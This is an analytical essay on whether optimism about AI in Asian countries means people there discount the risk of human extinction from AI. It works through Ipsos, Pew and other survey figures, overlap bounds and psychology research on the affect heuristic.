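# Does optimism about AI's benefits mean Asian publics discount the risk of extinction?

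## The claim and the survey questions behind it

Since at least 2020, pollsters have found that people in much of Asia expect more good from artificial intelligence (AI) than people in Europe and North America do. Pew Research Center's *Publics express a mix of views on AI, childhood vaccines, food* (2020) reported that majorities in most of the Asian publics surveyed called AI a good thing for society. The polling company Ipsos has surveyed attitudes to AI every year since 2022, and its spring 2026 survey found much the same. *Asia leads the world in AI optimism* (Kuan, 2026), from Ipsos's Malaysian office, described a "clear divide", with optimism strongest in Asia, well ahead of Western Europe and the United States.

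Over the same years, some AI researchers and company heads began to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. In 2023, hundreds of them, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a par with pandemics and nuclear war (The Japan Times, 2025). Pollsters have since asked people in many countries about this sentence, referred to here as the extinction statement.

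The well-known polls showing optimism about AI in Asia contain no question about extinction. Some readers compare these polls with warnings about that risk and conclude that Asian publics discount it. They may be right, but the conclusion needs other evidence.

### Who makes the claim

The most explicit version of the claim comes from Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo and a director of the AI Alignment Network, who listed reasons why Japan tends to be passive in discussions of existential risk from AI (roughly, threats to humanity's survival). His first reason was cultural. He said that polytheistic belief and friendly robots in anime incline people to see AI as a partner, "leading to underestimation of risks", but he cited no survey. Most of his other reasons have little to do with optimism: people hesitate to contradict superiors, they prefer concrete cases to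 abstract argument, the discussion takes place mainly in English, and a risk of that size is hard to see as real. Any of these could keep a country quiet about extinction even if its public were pessimistic about AI.

Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, made a broader claim in Asia Times. He wrote that the intensity of Western fears about AI escaping human control "contrasts sharply with Asia", where people usually regard the same technologies as tools. He thinks the fear is misplaced and traces it to films such as *WarGames* and *The Terminator* and to a European idea of the mind. His evidence about Asia is a short account of how classical Chinese and Indian thinkers understood intelligence. This history may explain an attitude, if the attitude exists, but he gives no figures for what people in Asia now believe.

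*Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026) cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of people in China, but only 35% of Americans, said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The headline suggests that China has few "doomers", people who expect AI to end in disaster, but the article gives no measure of how many Chinese people expect this. Its reporter, Vivian Wang, wrote that potential dangers still feel remote to people there, but she was referring to unemployment and inequality. She also reported that officials may be silencing pessimists, and that posts about self-driving car crashes had disappeared from the Chinese internet. If officials are silencing pessimists, the shortage of outspoken doomers is weak evidence about private opinion.

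A blogger who read the article that day inferred from Chinese optimism about AI that the Chinese are not doomers, and called AI doom "a projective fantasy" (New Savanna, *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers*, 2026).

Western survey figures can be misread in a similar way. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published a survey of Chinese students in which 82.9% of the men and 75.8% of the women were optimistic about AI's effect on society. Most Western citizens, it said, are instead more concerned with the dangers of transformative AI than with its upsides. Its figure for the United States came from Ipsos, which found that 35% of respondents saw more benefits than harms. But the other 65% include people who are unsure or who see an even balance, and the question was not about transformative AI.

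### What discounting a risk would mean

Surveys measure optimism about AI's benefits as the expectation that AI will bring more good than harm, or as excitement about it. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the end of humanity. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers any very large harm from AI, such as humans losing control of AI systems or someone using AI to make a biological weapon, whether or not it leads to extinction. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched may still think an AI-assisted epidemic is quite possible, so an answer about one risk is a poor substitute for an answer about the other. Some pollsters have asked Asian publics directly about catastrophe.

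People can discount a risk, or treat it as small, in three ways. They can think it unlikely, not worry about it regardless of how likely they think it is, or rank it below other issues, such as jobs or food prices.

Questions about likelihood, worry and ranking correspond loosely to a distinction that public opinion researchers already use. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warned that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. Likelihood questions measure thinking, worry questions measure feeling, and ranking questions come closer to action, since they ask what a person wants a government to spend its effort on. The reviewers found that the vast majority of AI survey questions in the database they used cover thinking,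 which leaves much less evidence about feeling. Most of the research they reviewed came from North America and Europe, and they urged caution about applying its findings elsewhere.

Thinking extinction likely, worrying about it and wanting it prioritized don't always go together, so it matters which one a writer means. One person may put the chance of extinction at one in ten and not worry, because she can do nothing about it. Another may think it very unlikely and still want the government to make preventing it a high priority, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Yamakawa's "underestimation" is about likelihood. Wang's remark that dangers feel remote is closer to worry. The extinction statement is about priority, and someone can agree with it without saying how likely extinction is.

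### Three claims of different strength

The claim also has several versions. The strongest, the logical claim, is that anyone optimistic about AI's benefits must be discounting the risk of extinction. The weaker individual claim is that optimists discount the risk more than other people in the same population do. The regional claim is that Asian publics discount the risk more than Western ones.

Optimism about AI's benefits does not logically imply discounting the risk of extinction. Suppose a woman believes there is a 95% chance that AI brings great benefit and a 5% chance that it kills everyone. If a pollster asks whether she expects AI to do more good than harm, she can truthfully say yes, because she thinks the good outcome is much more likely. Without contradicting herself, she can also worry about the 5% chance and want governments to treat it as seriously as nuclear war.

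The argument doesn't depend on her putting the risk as low as 5%. If she gave the good outcome a 60% chance and extinction 40%, she would still expect the good outcome, even though a 40% chance of extinction isn't small. At 5%, one could say she discounts the risk in the sense of thinking it unlikely, and she might well end up at the lower end of a coarse scale from "likely" to "unlikely".

A better objection is that a careful person weighs how good or bad the outcomes are as well as how likely. Count the great benefit as +1 and extinction as −L, where L is how many times worse extinction is than the benefit is good. Her expected value is then

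0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × L,

which is positive only while L is below 19. If she thinks extinction is a hundred times as bad as the benefit is good, she should say that the harms outweigh the benefits, and a yes from her would be a mistake. This does restrict what a careful optimist can believe, but it doesn't rescue the logical claim. With L at 10, the risk cancels 0.5 of an expected benefit of 0.95, which is more than half of it, and she still comes out in favour of AI. A positive balance is compatible with a very heavy entry on the other side. And a pollster who records her yes cannot tell whether she was comparing likelihoods, weighing stakes or thinking about the translation app on her phone.

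The individual claim could be true, but most published polls can't test it. They usually report the share of a sample that gave each answer to a single question, but testing the claim requires the share that gave two particular answers. Suppose half of a sample is excited about AI and half is nervous. The published percentages would be the same whether the nervous people were the excited ones or everybody else.

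Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports overlap among individuals, describing excitement and nervousness as nearly equal worldwide and "often felt by the same people". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation, similarly says that optimism about benefits "often coexists with" anxiety, but the international charts beside that line show national averages, which can't establish whether the same people feel both. The report's figures show that the share of Indians made nervous by AI products rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country in the survey, while excitement rose by 2. So nervousness can rise in an optimistic public without excitement falling. However, nervousness about AI products is quite different from fear of extinction.

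The regional claim is independent of the individual one. Suppose 80% of people are optimists in one country and 40% in another. In the first country, 45% of optimists and 70% of everyone else worry about extinction. In the second, the figures are 35% and 60%. Optimists are less likely to worry than others in both countries, by 25 points, yet exactly half of each country worries, so the individual claim is true and the regional claim is false. If instead 30% of people in the first country and 60% in the second worried, with no difference between optimists and others in either, the regional claim would be true, but optimism would have nothing to do with who worries within each country. Some other national difference, perhaps in news coverage, would have to explain the gap.

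### How optimistic Asian publics are

All of this assumes that Asian publics are optimistic about AI. The main source for that is the Ipsos AI Monitor. For the 2026 edition, Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April. Ipsos regularly asks respondents whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The shares agreeing in the Asian countries of most interest here were as follows.

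| Public | Agree that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|
| China | 85% |
| India | 80% |
| Indonesia | 77% |
| Thailand | 74% |
| Malaysia | 70% |
| Singapore | 68% |
| South Korea | 67% |
| Average of the countries surveyed | 55% |
| Japan | 50% |

Seven of the eight publics are 12 to 30 points above the international average, so Kuan's headline has a solid basis. But a phrase like "Asian optimism" hides the very wide spread within Asia. China is further from Japan (35 points) than from the international average (30 points).

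The question is also narrow. It covers products and services, which most people presumably take to mean the chatbots, maps and shopping apps they already use. It sets no time frame and doesn't mention more powerful future systems. Because respondents only compare benefits with drawbacks, their answers don't show how large they think the drawbacks are.

The KPMG survey that Wang used supports the premise with a differently worded question. The University of Melbourne ran it online with 48,340 people. Stanford HAI noted that online samples in emerging economies tend to contain too many young, urban and educated people, though the Melbourne researchers say that the differences between countries hold after they control for age and education. Their summary, Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, reports more trust in AI and more acceptance of it in emerging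 economies than in advanced ones. Economic development may therefore explain part of what looks like an Asian pattern. It can't explain all of it, since Singapore and South Korea are rich and still well above the Ipsos average.

At least one large poll found less optimism in Southeast Asia than in the world as a whole. Roupakia, writing for a University of Cambridge group, reported from the Lloyd's Register Foundation World Risk Poll that 36% of men and 30% of women in Southeast Asia believe AI will mostly benefit people over the next 20 years, compared with 42% and 35% worldwide. On Ipsos's question, by contrast, the four Southeast Asian countries in the table are 13 to 22 points above the average. The gap may come from differences in the polls' samples and the countries they cover, or from the questions themselves. People can like today's AI products without expecting the next two decades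 of AI to go well, and the longer-term expectation is surely closer to what the extinction warnings are about.

Japan, at 50% on the 2026 Ipsos measure, is not an optimistic public, and earlier data show the same. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, which draws on Ipsos data from 2024, describes Japanese opinion as close to that of several Western countries and in sharp contrast to the rest of Asia. It also cites an OECD finding that scepticism about generative AI is significantly higher in Japan than in other Asian countries. The article suggests that the causes are a bleak economic outlook, low trust in the authorities and little everyday use of AI. These are conjectures, which it supports by matching national traits to national attitudes, and fear of extinction isn't among them. Neither Japan's low optimism nor China's high optimism is therefore a sign of how seriously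 the public takes the risk of extinction.

Yamakawa, who says outright that a hopeful view of AI leads people to underestimate its risks, was writing about Japan, the least optimistic of these eight publics. The idea that the Japanese are at ease with intelligent machines is old. New Savanna (2022) quoted a Japanese writer who said that his compatriots "have no fear of our new robot overlords" and attributed the difference from the West to religion and the West's history of slavery. Fondness for robots in fiction evidently doesn't lead to approval of AI products. If optimism does lead people to discount extinction, Japan should discount it least of the Asian publics in the table.

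## Working out how many people must hold both views

If a survey asks about two views separately, such as whether people are excited and whether they are nervous, the two percentages set a minimum and a maximum for how many people hold both views, but don't give the exact number. In the earlier example, where half the sample was excited and half was nervous, this overlap could be anywhere from zero to 50%. If the two percentages add up to more than 100%, however, some people must have given both answers.

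In its spring survey, Ipsos (2026) found that AI products and services make 79% of Indians excited and 63% nervous. In a group of 100 Indians matching those figures, 21 aren't excited. Even if all 21 are nervous, the other 42 nervous people must be excited too. So at least 42 of the 100 are both excited and nervous. At most, 63 are both, which would happen if every nervous person were also excited.

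The same reasoning works for any pair of answers. If a share A gives one answer and a share B gives another, then:

- the smallest possible overlap is A + B − 100%, or zero if that comes out negative;
- the largest possible overlap is the smaller of A and B.

Mathematicians call these limits Fréchet bounds. In Japan, where 47% are excited and 31% are nervous, the minimum share who are both is zero, because the 53% who aren't excited could include everyone who is nervous.

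The calculation requires only that the same people answered both questions. Adding an Ipsos percentage to one from another pollster's sample would give a rough guess at best. It doesn't matter how many of the people who aren't excited disagreed and how many didn't know.

The table shows the results for the eight Asian publics of most interest. The last column is the smallest possible overlap divided by the share who are excited. For India, that is 42 ÷ 79, or 53%.

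| Public | Excited | Nervous | Both, at least | Both, at most | Least share of excited people who are also nervous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | 42% | 63% | 53% |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | 38% | 61% | 49% |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% | 24% | 53% | 34% |
| China | 83% | 40% | 23% | 40% | 28% |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% | 19% | 58% | 31% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 43% | 19% | 43% | 25% |
| South Korea | 74% | 40% | 14% | 40% | 19% |
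| Japan | 47% | 31% | 0% | 31% | 0% |

At a minimum, more than half of excited Indians and about half of excited Thais are also nervous. The true overlap is probably higher, because reaching the Indian minimum would require everyone who isn't excited to be nervous, including anyone who has no opinion about AI. How much higher depends on how strongly the two feelings are correlated. In Singapore, anywhere from 31% to 95% of excited people could be nervous.

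China has the most excited public in the table, at 83%, and one of the less nervous ones, which makes it the best case for carefree Asian optimism. But 79% of people there also told Ipsos that they use AI tools even though they don't always trust them. At least 62% of Chinese respondents (83 + 79 − 100) must therefore be excited and also say this, which is about three quarters of the excited. Doubting a chatbot's answers is a much milder reservation than fear.

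The limits can sometimes settle a comparison between countries. In Australia 36% are excited and 67% nervous, so the overlap is between 3% and 36%. In India it is between 42% and 63%. Even the lowest possible Indian figure is above the highest possible Australian one, so on these numbers a larger share of Indians than of Australians must hold both feelings. Indians are also almost as likely as Australians to be nervous, and more than twice as likely to be excited, so India's optimism is hard to read as a lack of worry.

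These minimums treat the published percentages as exact, which they aren't. Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 1,000 people per country for Google in autumn 2025 and gives a precision of plus or minus 3.8 points, or 5.3 after adjusting for weighting. The AI Monitor's samples are smaller, averaging about 735 people per country, so six points is a reasonable rough allowance. If both percentages were six points too high in every country, each minimum in the table would fall by 12 points, leaving India at 30%, China at 11% and South Korea at 2%. Sampling error is therefore a fair reason to dismiss the South Korean minimum, but not the Indian one.

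Some people also agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, so they count as both excited and nervous. If 10 of the 100 Indians answer this way, 69 of the other 90 are excited and 53 are nervous, so at least 32 of them (69 + 53 − 90) still hold both views. Each person who answers this way lowers the minimum by one, so it would reach zero if 42 of the 100 did.

That is a lot of automatic agreers, but online answers from India call for some care. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed seven countries online and included an instruction to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. In India 53% of respondents failed to follow it, compared with 31% in China. People who skim questions don't necessarily agree with everything, and the study's main results hardly changed when the researchers excluded those who failed. Still, India's 42% is less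 certain than the arithmetic makes it look.

### Questions that make people pick a side

The calculation works only if people can say yes to both questions. Many pollsters instead ask an either-or question, which puts benefit and risk at opposite ends of one scale, so nobody can rate both highly. The overlap is then zero only because of the question's design.

The best-known recent example is Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), which reported how people in 25 countries felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Respondents could say they were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. These are the results for the four Asian publics covered here that Pew surveyed, with the United States for comparison.

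| Public | More excited than concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More concerned than excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 22% | 61% | 16% | 1% |
| Japan | 16% | 55% | 28% | 1% |
| India | 16% | 39% | 19% | 26% |
| Indonesia | 14% | 49% | 32% | 5% |
| United States | 10% | 38% | 50% | 1% |

South Korea has the smallest share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI of all 25 countries, at 16%. That figure leaves out the 61% who said they were equally concerned and excited. Including them, 77% of South Koreans felt at least as much concern as excitement, compared with 88% of Americans. The two countries are 34 points apart on the narrower measure of concern but only 11 points apart on the broader one. The gap in excitement is 35 points on the same broad measure, with 83% of South Koreans but only 48% of Americans feeling at least as much excitement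 as concern.

Even people who chose "more excited than concerned" may be worried. A woman might rate her excitement at nine out of ten and her concern at six, while her neighbour, who doesn't think about AI much, might rate his excitement at two and his concern at three. Pew would count her as mainly excited and him as mainly concerned, even though she is twice as concerned as he is. The question compares two feelings, so the answers don't show how strong either one is.

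A question of this kind can also hide Asian optimism. In India 16% were more excited than concerned and in Indonesia 14%, against a median of 16% across the 25 countries. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* notes that "more excited" was not the largest group in any country. In 15 countries, including all four Asian countries in the table, the largest group was "equally concerned and excited". In the Ipsos survey, by contrast, 79% of Indians were excited.

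Part of the gap in India comes from who answered. Pew interviewed people there face to face, while Ipsos works online, and 35% of the Indians in Pew's sample had heard nothing about AI. A quarter did not answer the question about excitement and concern. Among those who answered, 53% were equally concerned and excited, which puts India much closer to Japan and South Korea.

The middle answer is ambiguous because people who feel a great deal of both could choose it, and so could people who feel very little of either. In South Korea, 61% chose it in Pew's survey, but only 40% told Ipsos that AI products make them nervous, so no more than 40% can be both excited and nervous. In Japan, 55% chose it, while the maximum from the Ipsos figures is 31%. The two pollsters used different samples about a year apart, which may explain some of the gap. Some people with mild feelings may also have chosen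 the middle answer. Or perhaps people will say that they are concerned about AI more readily than that it makes them nervous.

The survey for Google lends some support to the idea that concern is easier to admit. Ipsos offered four answers: excitement alone, concern alone, mostly excitement about the possibilities with some concern about the risks, and mostly concern with some excitement. In South Korea, 80% chose an answer that included concern about the risks, twice the share that said in the AI Monitor that AI products made them nervous.

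The mixed answers include both feelings, so readers can take the overlap directly from the results without calculating limits. It was 74% in both South Korea and Singapore, 65% in Japan and 60% in India. Among people who leaned towards excitement, 71% in South Korea, 80% in Singapore, 77% in Japan and 55% in India said they were also somewhat concerned.

India also had by far the largest share of people who chose excitement without concern, at 31%, compared with 19% in South Korea and about 10% in Singapore and Japan. So a sizeable minority of Indians are untroubled optimists, at least when asked about AI in general.

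These overlaps are probably a little too high. Some people will choose a ready-made answer that mentions risk even though they would never have raised a risk themselves, and respondents who felt neither excited nor concerned had no answer to choose. But this format loses much less information than Pew's, as long as reports keep the four answers separate. If a newspaper merged them into "65% of South Koreans are excited and 34% are concerned", it would turn the question back into an either-or one and leave out the concern that 46% of the sample had expressed.

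A scale with more points doesn't solve the problem if its ends are still opposites. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries, including India and China, whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society, on a scale from 1, "always an opportunity", to 7, "always a risk". Someone who thinks that AI could cure most diseases and could also destroy civilisation has no good number to choose. She will probably pick 4, and so will people who expect AI to change very little.

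When the researchers compared people with high and low perceptions of risk, they put scores of 5 to 7 in the high group and 1 to 3 in the low group, and left out the 4s. That was reasonable for testing whether people who see more risk than opportunity want regulation to put safety before innovation. (They do, more strongly than people who see more opportunity.) But the split removes many of the most ambivalent people, those who hold a positive and a negative view of AI at once. It also puts a person who scored 3, because she sees slightly more opportunity than risk, in the low group, even though she may think the risk is enormous. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the share of low scores in India or China as the share of people who discount the risk.

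### What people are nervous about

The overlap in the Ipsos figures shows that some people are both excited and nervous about AI. It isn't evidence of whether they worry about extinction, since they may be nervous about scams, surveillance, bad medical advice or their jobs.

Jobs are clearly a large part of the worry about AI in some places. In South Korea, Ipsos found that 55% of people expect AI to make the wider job market worse and only 14% expect it to improve. Assuming that the whole sample answered, at least 29% of South Koreans are excited about AI and also expect it to damage the job market, about double the minimum overlap between excitement and nervousness. Since only 40% are nervous, at least 15% expect harm to the job market without saying that AI products make them nervous. If the question about nervousness misses that many people who expect a fairly ordinary harm, it could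 easily miss people who take extinction seriously but feel comfortable with the AI on their phones.

It could also include many people who have never thought about extinction. Of the 63 nervous people among the 100 Indians, 15 might fear that AI could end humanity. Those 15 could all be among the 21 people who aren't excited, so that no optimist in the group has that fear, or they could all be excited. The Ipsos percentages would be the same either way.

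A pollster could apply the calculation to extinction by asking the same people whether they are excited about AI and whether they worry that it could cause extinction. Since 21% of Indians aren't excited, some excited Indians must be worried if more than 21% of the whole sample are. The threshold would be 17% in China, 26% in South Korea, 39% in Singapore and 53% in Japan, and it is lowest where the public is most excited. If the share of worried people were no higher than the threshold, the two percentages wouldn't show whether any excited people were worried, and the pollster would have to count the overlap from individual answers.

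## Checking whether optimists worry less than other people

Counting the optimists who worry about extinction doesn't show whether they worry less than other people. If 40% of Indians who are excited about AI worried about extinction, they would be discounting the risk more than other people only if more than 40% of other Indians worried about it. Pollsters rarely publish this comparison for AI, but psychologists have studied something close to it for other technologies since the 1970s. Their results are the best argument that optimists see less danger.

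### Why people who like a technology see less risk in it

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they tend to think it is. They linked both judgments to a person's overall evaluation of the technology. For example, someone who likes nuclear power tends to rate its benefits high and its risks low.

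In practice, risk and benefit probably rise together, if they are related at all. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, pointed out that very useful things can be safe or dangerous, but societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, which should leave few risky activities with little benefit. Yet people see smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit.

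They suggest that people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their general feeling about it, which is quicker than weighing the pros and cons. They call this the affect heuristic ("affect" is psychologists' word for feeling) and expect people to rely on it most when a judgment is complex or attention is limited.

Few people have ever tried to estimate the chance that AI ends humanity, and nobody has any experience to go on, so people may judge the risk by how they feel about AI in general. A woman who likes the AI on her phone may tell a pollster that the risk is small because her impression of AI is pleasant. If so, optimism could lead people to discount the risk, as some readers infer.

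Finucane and colleagues tested the idea on 54 psychology students in Western Australia, who rated how risky and how beneficial 23 activities and technologies were for Australian society. Half had to answer each item within 5.2 seconds. If people rely on feeling when short of time, the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit should be stronger in the hurried group.

The inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit was stronger among hurried students, but the size of the effect depends on what one correlates. A correlation runs from −1, where one rating always falls as the other rises, to +1, where they rise together. Across the 23 items, the correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.75 for the unhurried students and −0.80 for the hurried ones. These correlations are large partly because the students rated cigarettes and solar power at opposite extremes,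 but they were still −0.62 and −0.69 without those two items. However, they compare technologies rather than individual students.

If optimists worry less, a student who sees more benefit in nuclear power than her classmate should also see less risk in it. For each of 23 items, the researchers correlated students' ratings of benefit and risk. The average correlation was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. Without time pressure, the correlation was clearly negative for only two items, mobile phones and cars. For nuclear power it was −0.07, close to zero, compared with −0.30 under time pressure. Each item's correlation is based on fewer than 30 people, so the averages are a better guide than any single item.

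I would expect the hurried students to be the better model for most polls.

Finucane and colleagues suggest that the earlier American study showed stronger relations partly because its participants worked quickly through a longer set of tasks. People usually answer online surveys quickly too. Finucane and colleagues also acknowledge that Australians and Americans may see these hazards differently, which is a reason for caution about applying either result to Japan or India.

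A correlation can't show that one judgment influences the other, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 219 students in Oregon (213 by another count in the paper). The students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. Those who read that nuclear power has a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention any benefits.

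Individual students followed the pattern much less reliably than the averages suggest. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction in only half of the 657 cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, didn't change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues published their plans in advance, then repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022). The table shows the average change in the rating that the text did not mention.

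| What participants read | Rating the text did not mention | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The first three results fit the affect heuristic. The fourth doesn't, since playing down the benefits should have raised the perceived risk.

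The third row matches the inference about Asia. People who were told that a technology is very useful came to think it less risky, by about six tenths of a point. This effect is real but modest, and news about risk had a larger effect on perceived benefit. So if a poll found that people who are keen on AI worry less, the reason might be that worry reduces optimism. People who had heard the warnings would have become less keen, and the optimists would include many who had never heard them. This is quite plausible for Japan, given Yamakawa's remark that existential risk is discussed mainly in English.

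The mechanism is also less certain than the effect. Efendic and colleagues stress that neither they nor the original researchers showed that feeling connects the two ratings. Some people may take "risky" to mean "bad". Others may work out a net balance and report it whichever question they get. They turn two separate questions back into an either-or question, so a low rating for risk repeats their view that the technology is good on the whole.

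### How much worry an inverse relation leaves

To estimate how many optimists would still be concerned if the inverse relation did hold for AI and extinction, we can use an invented population of 1,000 people. In it, 67% are optimists, 56% are concerned about extinction, and the correlation between the two is −0.3, towards the stronger end of the correlations found among the Australian students.

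For yes-or-no answers, the share of people who are both is

p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)),

where p is the share of optimists, q the share of concerned people and r the correlation. The first term, 0.67 × 0.56 = 0.375, is the overlap one would get if the two answers were unrelated. The second is −0.3 × 0.233 = −0.070. The overlap is therefore about 30.5%, or 305 people, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

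| | Concerned | Not concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 305 | 365 | 670 |
| Everyone else | 255 | 75 | 330 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

Among the optimists, 305 of 670 (46%) are concerned about extinction, compared with 255 of 330 (77%) among the others. The individual claim is true in this population by a wide margin, but nearly half of the optimists are still concerned. Optimists also make up more than half of all the concerned people (305 of 560), because they outnumber the others about two to one.

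Other correlations change the split as follows, with the same 67% and 56%.

| Correlation | Optimists who are concerned | Others who are concerned |
|---|---|---|
| −0.62 (the lowest possible here) | 34% | 100% |
| −0.37 (average for the hurried students) | 43% | 82% |
| −0.30 | 46% | 77% |
| −0.12 (average for the unhurried students) | 52% | 64% |
| 0 | 56% | 56% |

At the lowest possible correlation, a third of optimists are concerned, which is the minimum overlap expressed as a share of optimists. The students' correlations also come from seven-point ratings, and converting such ratings to yes or no usually weakens the correlation. For two bell-shaped sets of ratings, each split at its middle, a correlation of −0.37 shrinks to about −0.24. In the invented population, that would mean 48% of optimists and 73% of the others are concerned.

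The same figures suggest that a national difference in optimism would, by itself, have a fairly small effect on concern. If optimists and others in a second population worried at the same rates, 46% and 77%, but only 40% of people were optimists, about 65% of that population would be concerned, compared with 56% of the first. A 27-point gap in optimism would produce a gap of about 9 points in concern, and only if nothing else about the two countries affected how much people worry.

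### Liking and fearing the same thing

Another line of research starts from the observation that people often have strong feelings both for and against something. In 1972 the psychologist Kalman Kaplan criticised attitude scales that run from bad to good for the same ambiguity that affects Pew's middle answer. He proposed asking two separate questions, so that people rate the good side of a thing while ignoring the bad, and vice versa.

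Researchers can use separate ratings to calculate how ambivalent a person is. A widely used formula, from Thompson, Zanna and Griffin (1995), subtracts the difference between the positive and negative ratings from their average. The woman in the earlier example, who rated her excitement at nine and her concern at six, scores 7.5 − 3 = 4.5. Her neighbour, who gave ratings of two and three, scores 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

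This research undermines the habit of reading a high benefit score as a low risk score. It doesn't refute the inverse relation, because positive and negative ratings can be separate and still be negatively correlated, as they are in most of the invented populations above.

Some psychologists think that people in East Asia hold mixed evaluations more readily. Peng and Nisbett, in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999), compared Chinese and American students. The Chinese students liked proverbs that contain a contradiction more than the Americans did. When shown two statements that seemed to conflict, the Americans favored one more strongly, while the Chinese students found some merit in both. Peng and Nisbett attributed the difference to a tradition of "dialectical" thinking, in which people expect the world to be full of opposites and change.

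If they are right, the correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk should be closer to zero in China, Japan and South Korea than among Western students. Optimism would then be weakest as evidence that people discount the risk in some of the countries where people most often cite it that way. In the invented population, changing the correlation from −0.3 to −0.12 would raise the share of optimists who are concerned from 46% to 52%.

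The theory has critics, however. Ho (2000) replied with a comment titled *Dialectical thinking: Neither Eastern nor Western*. Friedman, Chen and Vaid (2006) asked whether Chinese readers might have liked the proverbs for their poetic quality rather than their contradictions. The theory is also about traditions centred on China, so it offers little guidance on India or Indonesia.

Pew's results are at least compatible with it, since South Koreans and Japanese chose "equally concerned and excited" more often than Americans did. But so did the Indians who gave an answer, and that middle answer is ambiguous.

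Optimism about AI's benefits doesn't contradict fear of extinction, so people can hold both without tolerating a contradiction. Dialectical thinking could at most make the combination feel more natural.

### What the same people say about AI's good and bad sides

Research on AI itself offers little evidence on whether optimists worry less. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and remarked that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of task, was almost absent from the empirical ones. The extinction warnings are about AI at least that capable. The papers also covered the United States (28.3%) far more often than China (8.4%), Japan (6.0%), India (5.6%) or South Korea (5.6%).

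The best evidence that optimism and serious concern coexist comes from AI researchers. In October 2023, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 2,778 of them. One question was about the long-run effects of machines that can outperform humans at every task without help. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

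Multiplying the two shares shows that about a third of all respondents were optimistic and also put the chance of disaster at 5% or more. Many people who build AI for a living therefore hold views like those of the imagined woman who gave AI a 95% chance of great benefit and a 5% chance of killing everyone. This is strong evidence against the logical claim that optimism by itself rules out taking extinction seriously.

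It doesn't count against the individual claim, which depends on how the 48% compares with the figure for the other researchers. Theirs is very likely higher. Respondents had to divide 100% among the possible outcomes, so those who gave more to the good ones had less left for the bad, and the question itself partly creates the inverse relation between optimism and worry. The 48% is also a poor forecast for the Indian or Chinese public, because researchers have met the arguments about extinction many times, whereas someone who enjoys using a translation app may never have heard them.

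The largest body of evidence from ordinary users is *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude's users to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. They described what they hoped AI would do for them and then what might go against those hopes. Software based on Claude sorted the answers into categories.

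The researchers matched five benefits with five harms that come from the same use of AI:

- learning, and losing the ability to think for oneself;
- better decisions, and unreliable answers;
- emotional support, and emotional dependence;
- saving time, and merely seeming to;
- economic opportunity, and losing one's livelihood.

In each pair, people who raised the benefit were more likely to raise the harm as well. The two occurred together 1.6 to 3.0 times as often as they would have if unrelated, and the average correlation was +0.25. The link was strongest for emotional support. About 16% of people raised the benefit, 12% raised the harm and 22% raised at least one, so about 6% must have raised both, compared with 2% if the two had been unrelated.

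These correlations are positive, while those found for the affect heuristic are negative, but the studies measured different things. Finucane and colleagues asked every student to rate the same list, so a low risk rating meant that the student thought the risk was low. Anthropic recorded what people chose to talk about. Someone who never turns to Claude for comfort has no reason to mention either the comfort or the danger of depending on it, and leaving out both raises the correlation. People who talk at length also raise it, because they mention more of everything.

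The interviews also show some sign of the inverse relation. Worry about AI's effects on jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of how people felt about AI overall, and regions where more people worried about these effects were generally less positive. A person can understand the benefits and harms of a particular use well and still have an overall view of AI that depends on her worries.

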